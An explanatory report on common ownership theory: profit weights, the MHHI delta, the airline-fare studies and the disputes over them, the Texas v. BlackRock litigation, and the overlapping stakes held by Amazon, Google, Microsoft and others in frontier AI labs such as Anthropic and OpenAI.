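# Common ownership theory and overlapping investors in frontier AI labs

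## What is common ownership, and why might it weaken competition?

Common ownership means that the same outside investor holds shares in two or more competing firms. Lawyers often call it horizontal shareholding. It has become widespread in the United States because index funds and other diversified funds buy shares in most large companies in an industry. Some economists and lawyers think it makes rivals compete less aggressively, while others think the effect is small or absent. The question now also applies to frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because several of them share investors.

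An investor who owns a tenth of each of two rival firms can lose money when one of them cuts its price. Suppose the price cut earns that firm 10 million dollars more by drawing customers from the other, which loses 12 million because it sells less and has to lower its own price too. Someone who owns only the first firm benefits, but the investor who owns a tenth of both gains 1 million, loses 1.2 million, and would have preferred no price cut. *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017), which estimated that shared owners made US air fares 3 to 7 percent higher, starts from the same intuition that such an investor earns most when the two firms behave like divisions of one monopoly.

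Cross-ownership differs from common ownership in that one firm holds shares in its rival. If firm A owns 10 percent of firm B, a tenth of B's profit belongs to A, so A's managers have a reason not to hurt B even if they care only about A's own profit. Under common ownership, B's profit goes to some of A's shareholders rather than to A, and A's managers will consider it only if something makes them care about those shareholders' other holdings. A merger is the limiting case, in which the same people fully own and control both firms.

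### The profit weight

Most of the literature uses a model that Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published in 2000. They assumed that a manager maximises a weighted sum of the returns of the firm's owners, where each owner's return includes whatever that owner earns from rival firms. Kennedy, O’Brien and colleagues (2017), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, show that this reduces to a simple rule. Firm $j$ maximises its own profit plus a fraction of each rival's profit:

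$$\pi_j + \sum_{k \neq j} \lambda_{jk}\,\pi_k, \qquad \lambda_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,\beta_{ik}}{\sum_i \gamma_{ij}\,\beta_{ij}}$$

Here $\beta_{ik}$ is the share of firm $k$'s profit that belongs to investor $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is that investor's control weight, or influence over firm $j$'s decisions. The fraction $\lambda$ (lambda) is the profit weight. It is 0 when the firm ignores its rival's profit, as under separate ownership, and 1 when the firm values a dollar of its rival's profit as much as a dollar of its own, as after a merger.

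In *Horizontal Shareholding*, Elhauge (2016) explains the same idea in terms of costs. If a firm's shareholders also own half of its rival, every sale the firm takes from the rival costs those shareholders half the profit the rival would have made on it. The firm then sets prices as though the cost of making one more unit had risen by that amount.

Antitrust agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, which runs up to 10,000 for a monopoly. Common ownership adds a second part, the MHHI delta (the M is for "modified"). To compute it, multiply the market shares $s_j$ and $s_k$ of each pair of rivals by the profit weight, and add up:

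$$\text{MHHI delta} = \sum_j \sum_{k \neq j} \lambda_{jk}\, s_j\, s_k$$

### Two firms and one fund

Suppose a fund holds 10 percent of each of two firms. Each firm also has its own 20 percent shareholder, who owns nothing in the rival. Investors with no shares in the rival hold the other 70 percent, in stakes too small to affect the sums. Control is proportional to shares, so $\gamma$ equals $\beta$. The numerator of the profit weight is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The denominator adds the large holder's 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. The profit weight is therefore 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2.

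Now let the market price be $P = 1 - Q$, where $Q$ is total output, with no production costs, and let each firm choose its quantity while taking the other's as given. Firm 1 picks $q_1$ to maximise $(q_1 + \lambda q_2)(1 - q_1 - q_2)$, which requires $1 - 2q_1 - (1+\lambda)q_2 = 0$. The firms are alike, so each produces $1/(3+\lambda)$, and the price is

$$P = \frac{1+\lambda}{3+\lambda}$$

The price is 0.333 with separate owners and 0.375 with the fund, an eighth higher. Each firm has half the market, so the HHI is 5,000 and the MHHI delta is 2 × 0.2 × 50 × 50 = 1,000. For comparison, under the US merger guidelines in force when Elhauge wrote, a merger was presumed harmful if it raised the HHI by more than 200 to a level above 2,500.

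If the two 20 percent holders' shares were instead spread among small investors, the fund would still own 10 percent of each firm. But it would be the only shareholder large enough to affect the calculation, so the profit weight would rise to 0.01/0.01 = 1.

| Who owns each firm | Profit weight | Price | MHHI delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared owner | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Fund 10%, separate holder 20%, rest dispersed | 0.2 | 0.375 | 1,000 |
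| Fund 10%, rest dispersed, control proportional to shares | 1 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Fund 10%, rest dispersed, fund has no control | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |

The last two rows have identical shareholdings and differ only in the assumption about control, but changing that assumption raises the price from the level under ordinary two-firm competition to the monopoly level. In the third row, 90 percent of each firm belongs to people who lose money when it competes less aggressively with its rival, yet the manager ignores them because each holding is tiny. This is why critics think the results depend heavily on the control weights. Kennedy and colleagues, whose research had funding from the fund industry's trade body, call influence over managers a critical assumption and note that minority stakes do not obviously confer it. They add that directors of Delaware corporations owe a duty to the corporation and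 its minority shareholders, which a policy of competing less aggressively with rivals would seem to breach.

The theory's defenders have a reason for giving large holders extra weight. *How Horizontal Shareholding Harms Our Economy* (Elhauge, 2020) cites newer proofs that managers will soften competition to the extent that they care about their vote share or their chances of re-election. These proofs make proportional control less arbitrary, but they do not show how much any particular manager cares about the next vote, and the formula is very sensitive to that.

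### Elhauge's argument and its critics

Einer Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, built a legal case on this economics. His argument starts from incentives and doesn't require managers to talk to shareholders or competitors, because public filings already show who owns each firm and what else those owners hold. Two restaurants with the same owner have no reason to undercut each other, and partial overlap in ownership has a weaker form of the same effect. Among the overlaps he lists, BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Fidelity together held 19.2 percent of JPMorgan Chase, 16.9 percent of Bank of America and 21.9 percent of Citigroup in 2013 and 2014. He limits his concern to concentrated markets, roughly those with four or fewer major firms, and thinks a company is probably an exception if its dominant shareholder has no stake in its rivals.

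Kennedy and colleagues object that a fund company differs from the investor in the arithmetic above because funds compete for savers. If one fund gets firm A to raise its price, firm B also profits, and another fund that owns more of B may report the better return. The first fund would therefore have little reason to ask for the increase. The objection is strongest when funds hold different portfolios, because index funds that hold the same shares in the same proportions would all see the same gain in returns.

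Shareholders' incentives must also affect the firm's decisions. Elhauge's best example of influence through voting is the 2015 contest at the chemical company DuPont. Trian, an activist fund with no significant stake in DuPont's main seed rival, Monsanto, complained that DuPont was not investing aggressively in research to win market share, and that it had paid Monsanto for a patent licence instead of competing. DuPont's four largest shareholders held 19.4 percent of DuPont and 19.8 percent of Monsanto, which was worth nearly twice as much. They did not back Trian, which narrowly lost. DuPont's shares fell sharply and Monsanto's rose.

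The fall in DuPont's shares proves little, since traders may have liked Trian's plan. Monsanto's rise is better evidence, because it suggests that traders expected weaker competition from DuPont. But this is one vote, and the large funds may have had other reasons to support management. The headline of a USA Today report that Elhauge cites credited retail shareholders with DuPont's win, and they had no obvious motive to protect Monsanto.

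Common owners could also weaken competition through private meetings with firms. Azar and colleagues quote a former lawyer for a very large asset manager, who recalled that such meetings often turned to persuading firms to stop chasing market share and "exercise market power to get margins up". This would matter a great deal if it was typical, but the evidence is one anonymous recollection.

Elhauge sees a third route in how executives are paid and dismissed. He cites an estimate that general market conditions drive about 70 percent of the measures that determine executives' pay, and their own company's results only 30 percent. From 1993 to 2009, boards dismissed managers almost as readily for their industry's bad results as for their firm's. This rewards luck, so an owner of a single firm should dislike it. But a manager paid on industry results also has less to gain from a price war, which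 might suit an owner of the whole industry. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan, the economists who documented the dismissals, considered and rejected the anticompetitive explanation because the pattern persists in small firms and under broader definitions of an industry. Elhauge replies that small firms can be mavericks that diversified owners would want to rein in. He concedes that such pay also exists in unconcentrated markets, where his explanation is weak.

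The channel that is hardest to rule out requires no one to act. Azar and colleagues suggest that diversified owners may not demand tougher competition, which lets managers enjoy a "quiet life" with comfortable margins. A shareholder without stakes in the rivals could in principle sue directors for neglecting the firm's interests, but Kennedy and colleagues accept that the cost of such a suit might deter it. This channel is also hard to prove, because a fund that never asks for tougher competition looks the same whether it wants weaker competition or has not thought about the matter.

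### What section 7 of the Clayton Act covers

Elhauge's final premise is that American law already applies to these holdings. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger statute, forbids acquiring any part of a company's stock if the effect of acquiring or voting the shares "may be substantially to lessen competition". It exempts stock bought "solely for investment", provided the holder does not use it to reduce competition. Elhauge reads this exemption as protecting only investors who take no part in management or governance. On his reading, index funds don't qualify because they vote their shares, even though they choose them passively. He argues that even a wholly passive investor can be challenged under Section 7, though the challenger must meet a higher standard of proof.

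SIFMA (2025), the trade association of the US securities industry, answered in a court brief that liability for merely owning and voting noncontrolling shares in competitors would be unprecedented and contrary to the statute's plain language. Elhauge's position also has an internal tension, because the economic argument is most general when investors do nothing, which is also when the exemption is strongest. To overcome the exemption, a plaintiff will usually have to show what an investor did with its shares, and that revives the dispute about influence that the structural argument was supposed to avoid.

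### Texas v. BlackRock

*Texas v. BlackRock* is the test of this law in court. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard in November 2024, and thirteen states signed the amended complaint in January 2025. The three asset managers together owned between 24.94 and 34.19 percent of each of seven publicly traded coal producers, and smaller stakes in two more. The states allege that the three firms used those shares to make the coal producers mine less, by joining climate initiatives, voting against directors and pressing the producers' managers in meetings.

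According to the complaint, the price of thermal coal rose by 25.5 percent between 2019 and 2022, while the listed companies cut output by 19.2 percent. In the narrower market for coal from the southern Powder River Basin, the listed companies cut output by 18.2 percent, while privately held ones raised theirs by 6.1 percent. This difference is the most persuasive part of the states' evidence because both groups faced the same prices. The defendants argue that the comparison should start in 2020, when the pandemic had already reduced demand, and that output rose after that.

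On 1 August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle let nearly all the states' claims go ahead. He wrote in the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, 2025) that he knew of no earlier court that had decided whether horizontal shareholding can violate section 7, and that the section's text does not rule it out. A minority stake can be enough to violate section 7. In 1957 the Supreme Court found that du Pont's 23 percent stake in General Motors gave it sufficient influence. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department supported the states.

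However, the ruling is narrower than Elhauge's theory. Kernodle stressed that the states had alleged the acquisition and use of shares to reduce competition, not "mere common ownership". An investor who votes and talks to management keeps the exemption as long as it does not lessen competition or try to. The judge also had to assume at this stage that the states' allegations were true, so the decision does not establish what the funds did.

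The alleged facts also don't fit the economic model closely. In that model, each firm's manager independently competes less aggressively because investors who own shares in both the firm and its rivals profit as a result. The states allege that three investors made an agreement and openly pressured the producers, motivated by climate commitments as well as profit. If the states win, the case would show that shareholders may not use their votes to reduce an industry's output. It would leave open whether a fund breaks the law by owning shares in rival companies without trying to influence them.

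Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and denied acting unlawfully. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, it also accepted five years of "Passivity Commitments". It will not urge companies to reduce carbon emissions or threaten to sell shares to influence them, and it will vote solely to advance the financial interests of each fund's investors. Under common ownership theory, that last promise could favor weaker competition, because investors in a fund that owns several rivals gain when those rivals compete less.

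BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. In March 2026 they asked the court to narrow it, arguing that claims based on electricity purchases are too remote from coal. The states opposed the request in April, and the latest entry in Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*, dated 5 May, reports a further argument from the two companies for narrowing the claims. Texas, the lead plaintiff, will soon have a new attorney general. Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG* reports that Johnson, a Democrat, won the November 2026 election. The other states sue in their own right, so Texas could withdraw without ending the case.

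## Did common ownership raise air fares?

Airlines are well suited to testing the theory because each route is a separate market with its own fares, carriers and mix of shareholders. In a 2018 *Journal of Finance* study, Azar and colleagues used a government sample of one in ten US airline tickets from 2001 to 2014. They treated each pair of airports as a market and dropped routes with fewer than 20 passengers a day. That left more than a million observations, each the average fare of one carrier on one route in one quarter. They took shareholdings mainly from institutional investors' filings, counted all funds run by the same company as one owner, and ignored stakes below 0.5%.

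Airline ownership overlapped heavily. At the end of 2016, the seven largest shareholders of American Airlines together held 49.55 percent of the company, and all seven were also among Southwest's ten largest shareholders. The average MHHI delta, the part of the concentration index that comes from shared owners, rose from about 1,400 points in 2001 to about 2,500 in 2014. The 2014 level was more than ten times the 200-point increase that triggered a presumption of harm under the merger guidelines.

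### The fare estimates

The main regression asks whether a carrier's fare on a route rises when that route's MHHI delta rises:

$$\log(p_{rjt}) = \beta\,\text{MHHI delta}_{rt} + \gamma\,\text{HHI}_{rt} + \theta X_{rjt} + \alpha_t + \nu_{rj} + \varepsilon_{rjt}$$

Here $p_{rjt}$ is carrier $j$'s average fare on route $r$ in quarter $t$. The term $\nu_{rj}$ accounts for anything permanent about a carrier on a route, such as a hub at one end, and $\alpha_t$ accounts for anything that moves all fares in a quarter. The controls in $X$ include the number of nonstop carriers, the presence of Southwest or another low-cost airline, the share of passengers who change planes, and population and income at both ends of the route. The regression allows the effect of distance to vary by quarter because fuel prices matter more on long routes.

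In the simplest version, $\beta$ is 0.192, with the index measured from 0 to 1. An increase of 2,000 points, or 0.2, is therefore associated with fares about 4 percent higher. Across versions, the estimated increase ranges from 3 to 7 percent, which is large for an industry whose average net profit margin was 4 percent in 2015.

Azar and colleagues estimate that common ownership reduced passenger numbers on the average route by about 4 percent. If fares had risen because investors bought airlines whose routes were about to become busier, passenger numbers should have risen too. Fares also rose after increases in MHHI delta rather than before them. When the researchers recalculated MHHI delta as if only shareholders ranked below the top ten had any control, its link with fares disappeared.

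"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" separately tests for an effect on fares using BlackRock's purchase of Barclays Global Investors, announced in June 2009 and completed that December. Airline shares were a small part of both portfolios, so expected fares on particular routes are unlikely to have motivated the deal. But the deal did change the ownership of some airlines. Barclays was AirTran's fifth-largest shareholder and BlackRock its seventeenth, and together they would have been the second-largest. American's ownership barely changed because BlackRock had no large stake there to add to Barclays's.

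For each route, the authors calculated how much MHHI delta would have risen in early 2009 if the two companies had already combined. The average increase was 91 points. They then compared fares on the third of routes with the largest increases to fares on the third with the smallest. The gap in fares between the two groups showed no trend before the announcement, but afterwards fares rose more on the routes with the largest increases. The estimates imply that the purchase raised fares by about half a percent and common ownership as a whole by 10 to 12 percent.

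The half-percent figure is more credible than 10 or 12 percent, which requires assuming that an effect estimated from a change of about 91 points holds for a change more than twenty times as large. The results are statistically significant for 2012 and 2014 but not for 2010, 2011 or 2013, although the five-year average is significant. Several airline mergers and a recession also occurred in the same period, and the study could control for them only approximately.

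### Ownership or market shares?

MHHI delta multiplies profit weights by market shares, so it can change even when no investor trades. With two equal carriers and a profit weight of 0.2, it is 1,000, as in the earlier example. If one carrier grows to 80 percent of the route and the shareholders stay the same, MHHI delta falls to 2 × 0.2 × 80 × 20 = 640. Whatever made that carrier grow, such as a better schedule, probably affected fares as well. The correlation between fares and MHHI delta could therefore come from market shares alone.

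Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) conclude in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* that common ownership did not raise fares. In *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry* (2022), they describe a test using two artificial versions of the common ownership index, which is calculated from market shares and ownership. One version combined real market shares with placebo ownership, and the other real ownership with placebo market shares. If ownership were raising fares, only the version with real ownership should have tracked them. Instead, fares rose strongly with the version that had placebo ownership and showed no significant link to the one that had real ownership.

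The original authors, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, replied the same year in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"* (2022). They show that the placebo market shares did not stay fixed at their level in one chosen quarter, as intended. When a carrier was absent from a route, Dennis and colleagues set its share to zero without raising the other carriers' shares to fill the gap. If three carriers have equal shares and each puts a weight of 0.2 on each rival's profits, the artificial index drops from 1,333 to 444 when one leaves, although the ownership of the other two hasn't changed. Fares tend to rise when a competitor leaves, so the artificial index falls just as fares go up, and this can hide a positive effect of common ownership on fares.

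Azar and colleagues built their own version, which covers only the carriers present in two successive quarters, averages the change in their profit weights, and adds up those changes over time. This measure has almost no correlation with market shares, and fares do rise with it. When they use it to isolate the part of MHHI delta that comes from ownership, a 2,000-point increase is associated with fares roughly 5 to 7 percent higher. This suggests that market shares had biased the original estimate downwards.

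The criticism of the fixed-share test is convincing because the flaw is arithmetical and easy to check. But the reply does not address the other test, in which an index with placebo ownership and real market shares still predicts fares. A correlation between fares and MHHI delta is therefore weak evidence about ownership. That test's result is also hard to reconcile with the original study's placebo, which kept real market shares, gave control to minor shareholders, and found no effect.

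### Estimates without MHHI delta

Kennedy and colleagues have a more basic objection, that MHHI delta cannot be treated as a cause of fares. In the theory, ownership, costs and demand determine both fares and market shares. MHHI delta depends on those shares, so it is an outcome of competition on a route, like the fare. In their example of two firms with different costs, two patterns of shared ownership produce the same total index of 6,000 but different prices, 0.462 and 0.467, and other patterns raise the price while lowering the index. Even a perfectly measured link between fares and the index would not show how a change in ownership affects fares.

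Kennedy and colleagues first reproduced the original regression and found a fare effect of 3.7 percent, compared with the 4 percent that Azar and colleagues had found. They then replaced MHHI delta with the average profit weight among the carriers on each route, a measure that contains no market shares. A plain regression still linked higher weights to higher fares. But investors may choose airlines they expect to raise fares, so Kennedy and colleagues used two instruments, meaning variables that should shift ownership without otherwise affecting fares. One was whether BlackRock's purchase affected the route, and the other was how many of the route's airlines belonged to the Russell 1000 share index. With these instruments, more common ownership was associated with lower fares.

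They present this as a check on the earlier work, not as an estimate of the true effect, because a single average can't capture how ownership interacts with conditions on each route. The Russell instrument is also questionable because routes with more airlines in the index will often have more airlines altogether. That lowers fares whoever owns the airlines, and the controls may not fully remove this effect.

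Their main evidence is a structural model that estimates travellers' demand and airlines' pricing decisions together. The model multiplies the weight managers place on each rival's profits by a scaling factor. A factor of 1 means managers weigh shareholders' interests in proportion to their votes, as the original study assumed, and a factor of 0 means they ignore rivals' profits. The estimated factor differs significantly from 1 but not from 0.

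Tecu (2021), in *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, answers that failing to find an effect is different from showing that there is none. That is fair, since a factor slightly above 0 would also be hard to reject. But the rejection of 1 suggests that managers give shared owners less weight than the proportional formula assumes, and the MHHI delta of 2,500 depends on that formula.

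José Azar, first author of the 2018 paper, has since moved closer to his critics' view of its method. Azar and Ribeiro (2024) write that the approach has "well-known limitations", which the 2018 paper had already acknowledged.

### Votes and bankruptcies

The result also depends on assumptions about who controls an airline. Azar and colleagues count only shares for which an investor reports voting power. Dennis and colleagues find that the link with fares loses statistical significance if they assume instead that all shares confer influence, or that investors exert influence by threatening to sell. They add that fund companies classify their voting power inconsistently, partly because the official instructions are vague. Tecu accepts that the data are imperfect but sees no reason why counting non-voting shares as voting ones would improve them. If investors influence airlines by voting, the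 estimated effect should weaken when non-voting shares are counted, but nobody has independently established that voting is how they do it.

At least one major airline was in bankruptcy in half of the quarters studied. The data do not include institutional holdings for these periods, so Azar and colleagues carried forward the last known figures, which assumes that shareholders kept their influence. Dennis and colleagues assumed instead that shareholders of a bankrupt airline lost either their control or their claim on its profits, and found a much weaker correlation between common ownership and fares.

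Tecu objects that control passes in bankruptcy to creditors, who probably include some of the same financial institutions. Setting shareholders' control to zero also makes measured common ownership drop suddenly and then jump back, though actual common ownership may not have done so. The original study had already reported similar estimates when it left out every quarter in which a major airline was bankrupt. It found no effect among bankrupt carriers alone, as one would expect if shareholders had lost control, though that sample is small. Leaving out the bankruptcy quarters is the better test because it requires no assumption about who controlled the airline.

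### Why a diversified owner might want cheap flights

Index funds own far more than airlines. If fares fall, travellers have more money to spend on hotels, restaurants and other things, and companies that buy tickets for their staff have lower costs. An investor that owns shares across the economy may gain more from this than it loses on its airlines. Barbara Novick of BlackRock made this argument in 2019 in defence of index funds.

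Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, put it into a model. A firm's markup, the part of its price above cost, is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{\theta}(1-s_n)\left[s + (1-s)\,\lambda^{\text{intra}} - \lambda^{\text{inter}}\right]$$

where $s$ is the firm's share of its market, $s_n$ is its industry's share of the economy, and $\theta$ measures how readily consumers switch between the products of different industries. The profit weight on rivals in the same industry is $\lambda^{\text{intra}}$, and the weight on firms in other industries is $\lambda^{\text{inter}}$. For a carrier with half of its market and separate owners, the square bracket equals 0.5. If its owners also hold rival airlines and nothing else, so that $\lambda^{\text{intra}}$ is 0.3, the bracket rises to 0.65. If they hold everything and both weights are 0.3, it falls to 0.35, and the markup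 is lower than under separate ownership.

Azar and Vives extended the airline data to 2019 and replaced MHHI delta with the average profit weights. They measured the weight on other industries using the other companies in the S&P 500. United's shareholdings at the end of 2014 implied that it should value a dollar of profit at either other airlines or non-airline companies at 31 cents. Fares rose with the weight on other airlines and fell with the weight on other industries. The coefficients were 0.158 and −0.144 in the version with full controls, which used instruments that contain no market shares. At the average weights, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving fares between 1 and 2 percent higher. The same pattern appeared when they used only ownership changes that came from mergers between financial institutions.

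Azar and Vives partly answer Kennedy and colleagues, because they find a positive within-industry effect without relying on MHHI delta. When they leave out the cross-industry weight, the within-industry coefficient falls to 0.072 but stays positive, so the cross-industry effect doesn't explain why Kennedy and colleagues found a negative within-industry effect. The choice of instruments is a more likely reason, along with differences in the period and in the measure of ownership.

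Azar and Vives also conclude that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have lowered fares overall, while other shared owners have raised them. The conclusion about the three index managers is fragile. It combines two large coefficients, 0.549 on their airline holdings and −0.422 on their other holdings. At the study's average weights (0.18 and 0.21), these roughly cancel, so the direction of the effect depends on the route. The two kinds of ownership also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to separate their effects precisely. The more reliable lesson is that an investor's holdings outside an industry can change what it wants from the firms inside it.

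### Evidence from outside the airline industry

Fund managers do not set air fares, so common ownership could only affect them indirectly. In a 2023 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Martin Schmalz proposed that it does so through managers' pay. As Tecu explains it, a manager whose wealth depends little on the firm's performance has less reason to make the difficult changes that cut costs. A firm with higher costs competes less aggressively, and shareholders who also own its rivals lose less from that. These shareholders only have to tolerate such a pay package, and need not have any view about particular routes. The four economists found that executives' total wealth was less sensitive to performance at firms with stronger ownership links to their competitors.

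The airline data fit this account to some extent. In Azar and Vives's regressions, a carrier's average profit weight across the airline industry has about twice the effect of its weight on the rivals it meets on a particular route, as one would expect if ownership changes how a company competes in general. But weak incentives have other possible causes, such as a company's size or the lack of a shareholder with enough at stake to bargain hard over pay. The pay study supports a link between common ownership and weak incentives, but it does not show that those incentives raise prices.

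The best-known study of breakfast cereal points the other way. In a 2021 working paper, Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson used supermarket sales to estimate demand for cereals, then tested whether manufacturers maximise only their own profits or also give rivals' profits the weight implied by the common ownership formula. The formula implied large price effects, but the own-profit model fitted the data better. This method does not use MHHI delta, but its conclusion depends on the demand model being right. It also takes ownership as given, as Azar and Vives note of structural work in general.

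Results for other industries are mixed. In a 2017 study of banks by Jacob Gramlich and Serafin Grundl, which used profit weights, the sign of the estimated effect changed with the specification, according to Kennedy and colleagues. Azar and Vives cite a 2022 study by Albert Banal-Estañol, Jo Seldeslachts and Xavier Vives that found the same opposing effects of within-industry and cross-industry ownership in a large sample of industries, though with less detailed price data.

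### What both sides accept

Both sides agree that fares and MHHI delta rise together in the airline data. Kennedy and colleagues reproduced the correlation. Dennis and colleagues had earlier blamed it partly on how the original study cleaned its ticket data, but now find that more standard filters make virtually no difference. Both sides also agree that the correlation is weaker on routes with few passengers, and that it shrinks if shareholders of bankrupt airlines are assumed to have no control.

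Neither side now treats the original regression as proof of cause and effect. Azar and colleagues explicitly disclaim that reading, and they agree that market shares biased the estimate, though they think the bias made it too low. The two sides still disagree about whether common ownership affects fares once market shares are removed from the calculation. Azar and colleagues find that it does, using several methods, while Kennedy and colleagues find no increase in fares using theirs.

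## Who owns the frontier AI labs, and do the stakes soften competition?

The shared owners in the airline studies were mostly investment funds. Many funds also hold shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, but several of the labs' largest outside shareholders are technology companies, three of which sell their own AI models. Much of the overlap is therefore cross-ownership, in which a firm holds shares in a rival, and the theory predicts different effects on how the investing firm and the rival compete.

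### The stakes

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO*, the final prospectus shows that its two largest outside holders are Amazon, with 14.6 percent, and Google, with 13.4 percent. OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less exact. Capital Brief puts Microsoft's stake at 27 percent at OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Four months later, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced new investment of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, which diluted the other shareholders. Siegler, in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calculates each stake after that round. SoftBank reports its own holding, which EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026) puts at about 13 percent.

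| Holder | Lab | Stake | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.6% | November 2026 | Prospectus |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.4% | November 2026 | Prospectus |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | about 2.6% | February 2026 | Siegler's estimate |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | about 1.3% | February 2026 | Siegler's estimate |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 27%, then about 23% | October 2025, February 2026 | Announcement, then Siegler's estimate |
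| SoftBank | OpenAI | about 13% | November 2026 | SoftBank's disclosures |
| Amazon | OpenAI | 1.8%, or 5.9% if it pays in the full $50 billion | February 2026 | Siegler's estimate |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | about 4% | February 2026 | Siegler's estimate |
| Google | xAI, through SpaceX | size uncertain | 2026 | Indirect holding |

The February estimates are out of date. Nvidia and Microsoft bought more Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private placement at the time of the listing, and Google bought about $10 billion of that placement. OpenAI reportedly raised a further $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). The new shares are less than 1 percent of the company, so they barely change the older stakes.

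Amazon's 14.6 percent stake understates its interest in Anthropic because Amazon also owns notes that it can convert into shares, though only while its stake is at or below 12 percent. Full conversion would raise the stake to 23.6 percent. The notes gain value when Anthropic's shares do, even if Amazon cannot convert them yet, so its exposure to Anthropic's profits is between 14.6 and 23.6 percent. Google also has a ceiling, which Fortune (2026) reports as 15 percent.

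Google has a diluted financial interest in xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, through SpaceX. Google and the fund company Fidelity together paid $1 billion for about a tenth of SpaceX in 2015, and SpaceX now owns xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes. If Google owned 5 percent of SpaceX, it would lose 5 cents through that stake for each dollar of profit it took from xAI.

### Rivals, suppliers and funds

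Google sells its Gemini models to many of the business customers that Anthropic wants for its Claude models. Amazon has its Nova models, and Microsoft also develops its own. When their own products do well, these three companies can lose money on their stakes in the labs, which, under common ownership theory, could weaken competition.

Nvidia's position is different because it sells chips to the labs. So do Broadcom and AMD, which also joined the Anthropic placement, along with the memory maker Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC. In the standard model, softer competition raises prices and reduces output. The labs would then need fewer chips, so a supplier with small stakes in two labs could easily lose more on its sales than it gained on its shares.

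The remaining holders are financial investors. SoftBank has the biggest such stake in OpenAI but, on Siegler's count, none in Anthropic, so it has no reason to protect Anthropic's profits. Many others have backed both. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, cites a count of at least 95 investors in both labs by the data company PitchBook. They include the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Founders Fund. (The article also lists Google among the owners of OpenAI, but Siegler puts Google's stake there at zero, and it remains unconfirmed.)

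Venture firms used to regard backing two direct competitors as a conflict of interest. Sound Ventures, an early exception, asked the chief executives of both labs for permission. But when that was the norm, venture firms typically held large stakes and board seats. Accel, for example, owned 11.4 percent of Facebook when Facebook went public and had a partner on its board. Few of the 95 shared investors can have anything comparable in labs this large, and some bought their shares from employees or earlier investors. The number of shared investors is therefore a poor guide to their influence.

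### Who controls the labs

Amazon and Google generally cannot vote their Anthropic shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic partners mainly hold Class N stock, which earns the same profits as ordinary Class A stock but has no vote except where the law requires one. The seven founders control a company that holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits.

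The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay. Whether the trust or the founders have the final say, outside investors are in the minority. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

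The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business. After the restructuring, the foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion, slightly less than Microsoft's $135 billion, so the largest shareholder did not control the board.

The standard formula does not fit these arrangements well. It weights each owner's financial interests by that owner's influence. The trust has a great deal of influence but no financial interest, so it adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator, and the result is the same as if the trust did not exist. The OpenAI Foundation is easier to fit in. If it has complete control and owns no shares in rivals, OpenAI's profit weight on every rival is 0.

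### What the profit weights imply

Google's profit weight on Anthropic is about 0.134. If Google wins a Gemini contract that would have earned Anthropic $10 million in profit, Google's Anthropic shares lose $1.34 million in value. If the contract earns Google $8 million, Google is still $6.66 million better off. The stake would change Google's decision only if the contract were worth less than $1.34 million to Google. Google needs no influence over Anthropic for this effect, because the stake softens Google's own decision to compete.

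In the other direction, Anthropic's weight on Google's profits is about 0. Anthropic owns no part of Google, and Google has no vote it could use to make Anthropic's managers consider Google's profits. If Anthropic takes a customer from Gemini, the whole gain goes to Anthropic's shareholders.

The two-firm model from the start of the report shows what this asymmetry does. If only firm 1 gives weight $\lambda$ to its rival's profit, firm 1 produces $(1-\lambda)/(3-\lambda)$, firm 2 produces $1/(3-\lambda)$, and the price is

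$$P = \frac{1}{3-\lambda}$$

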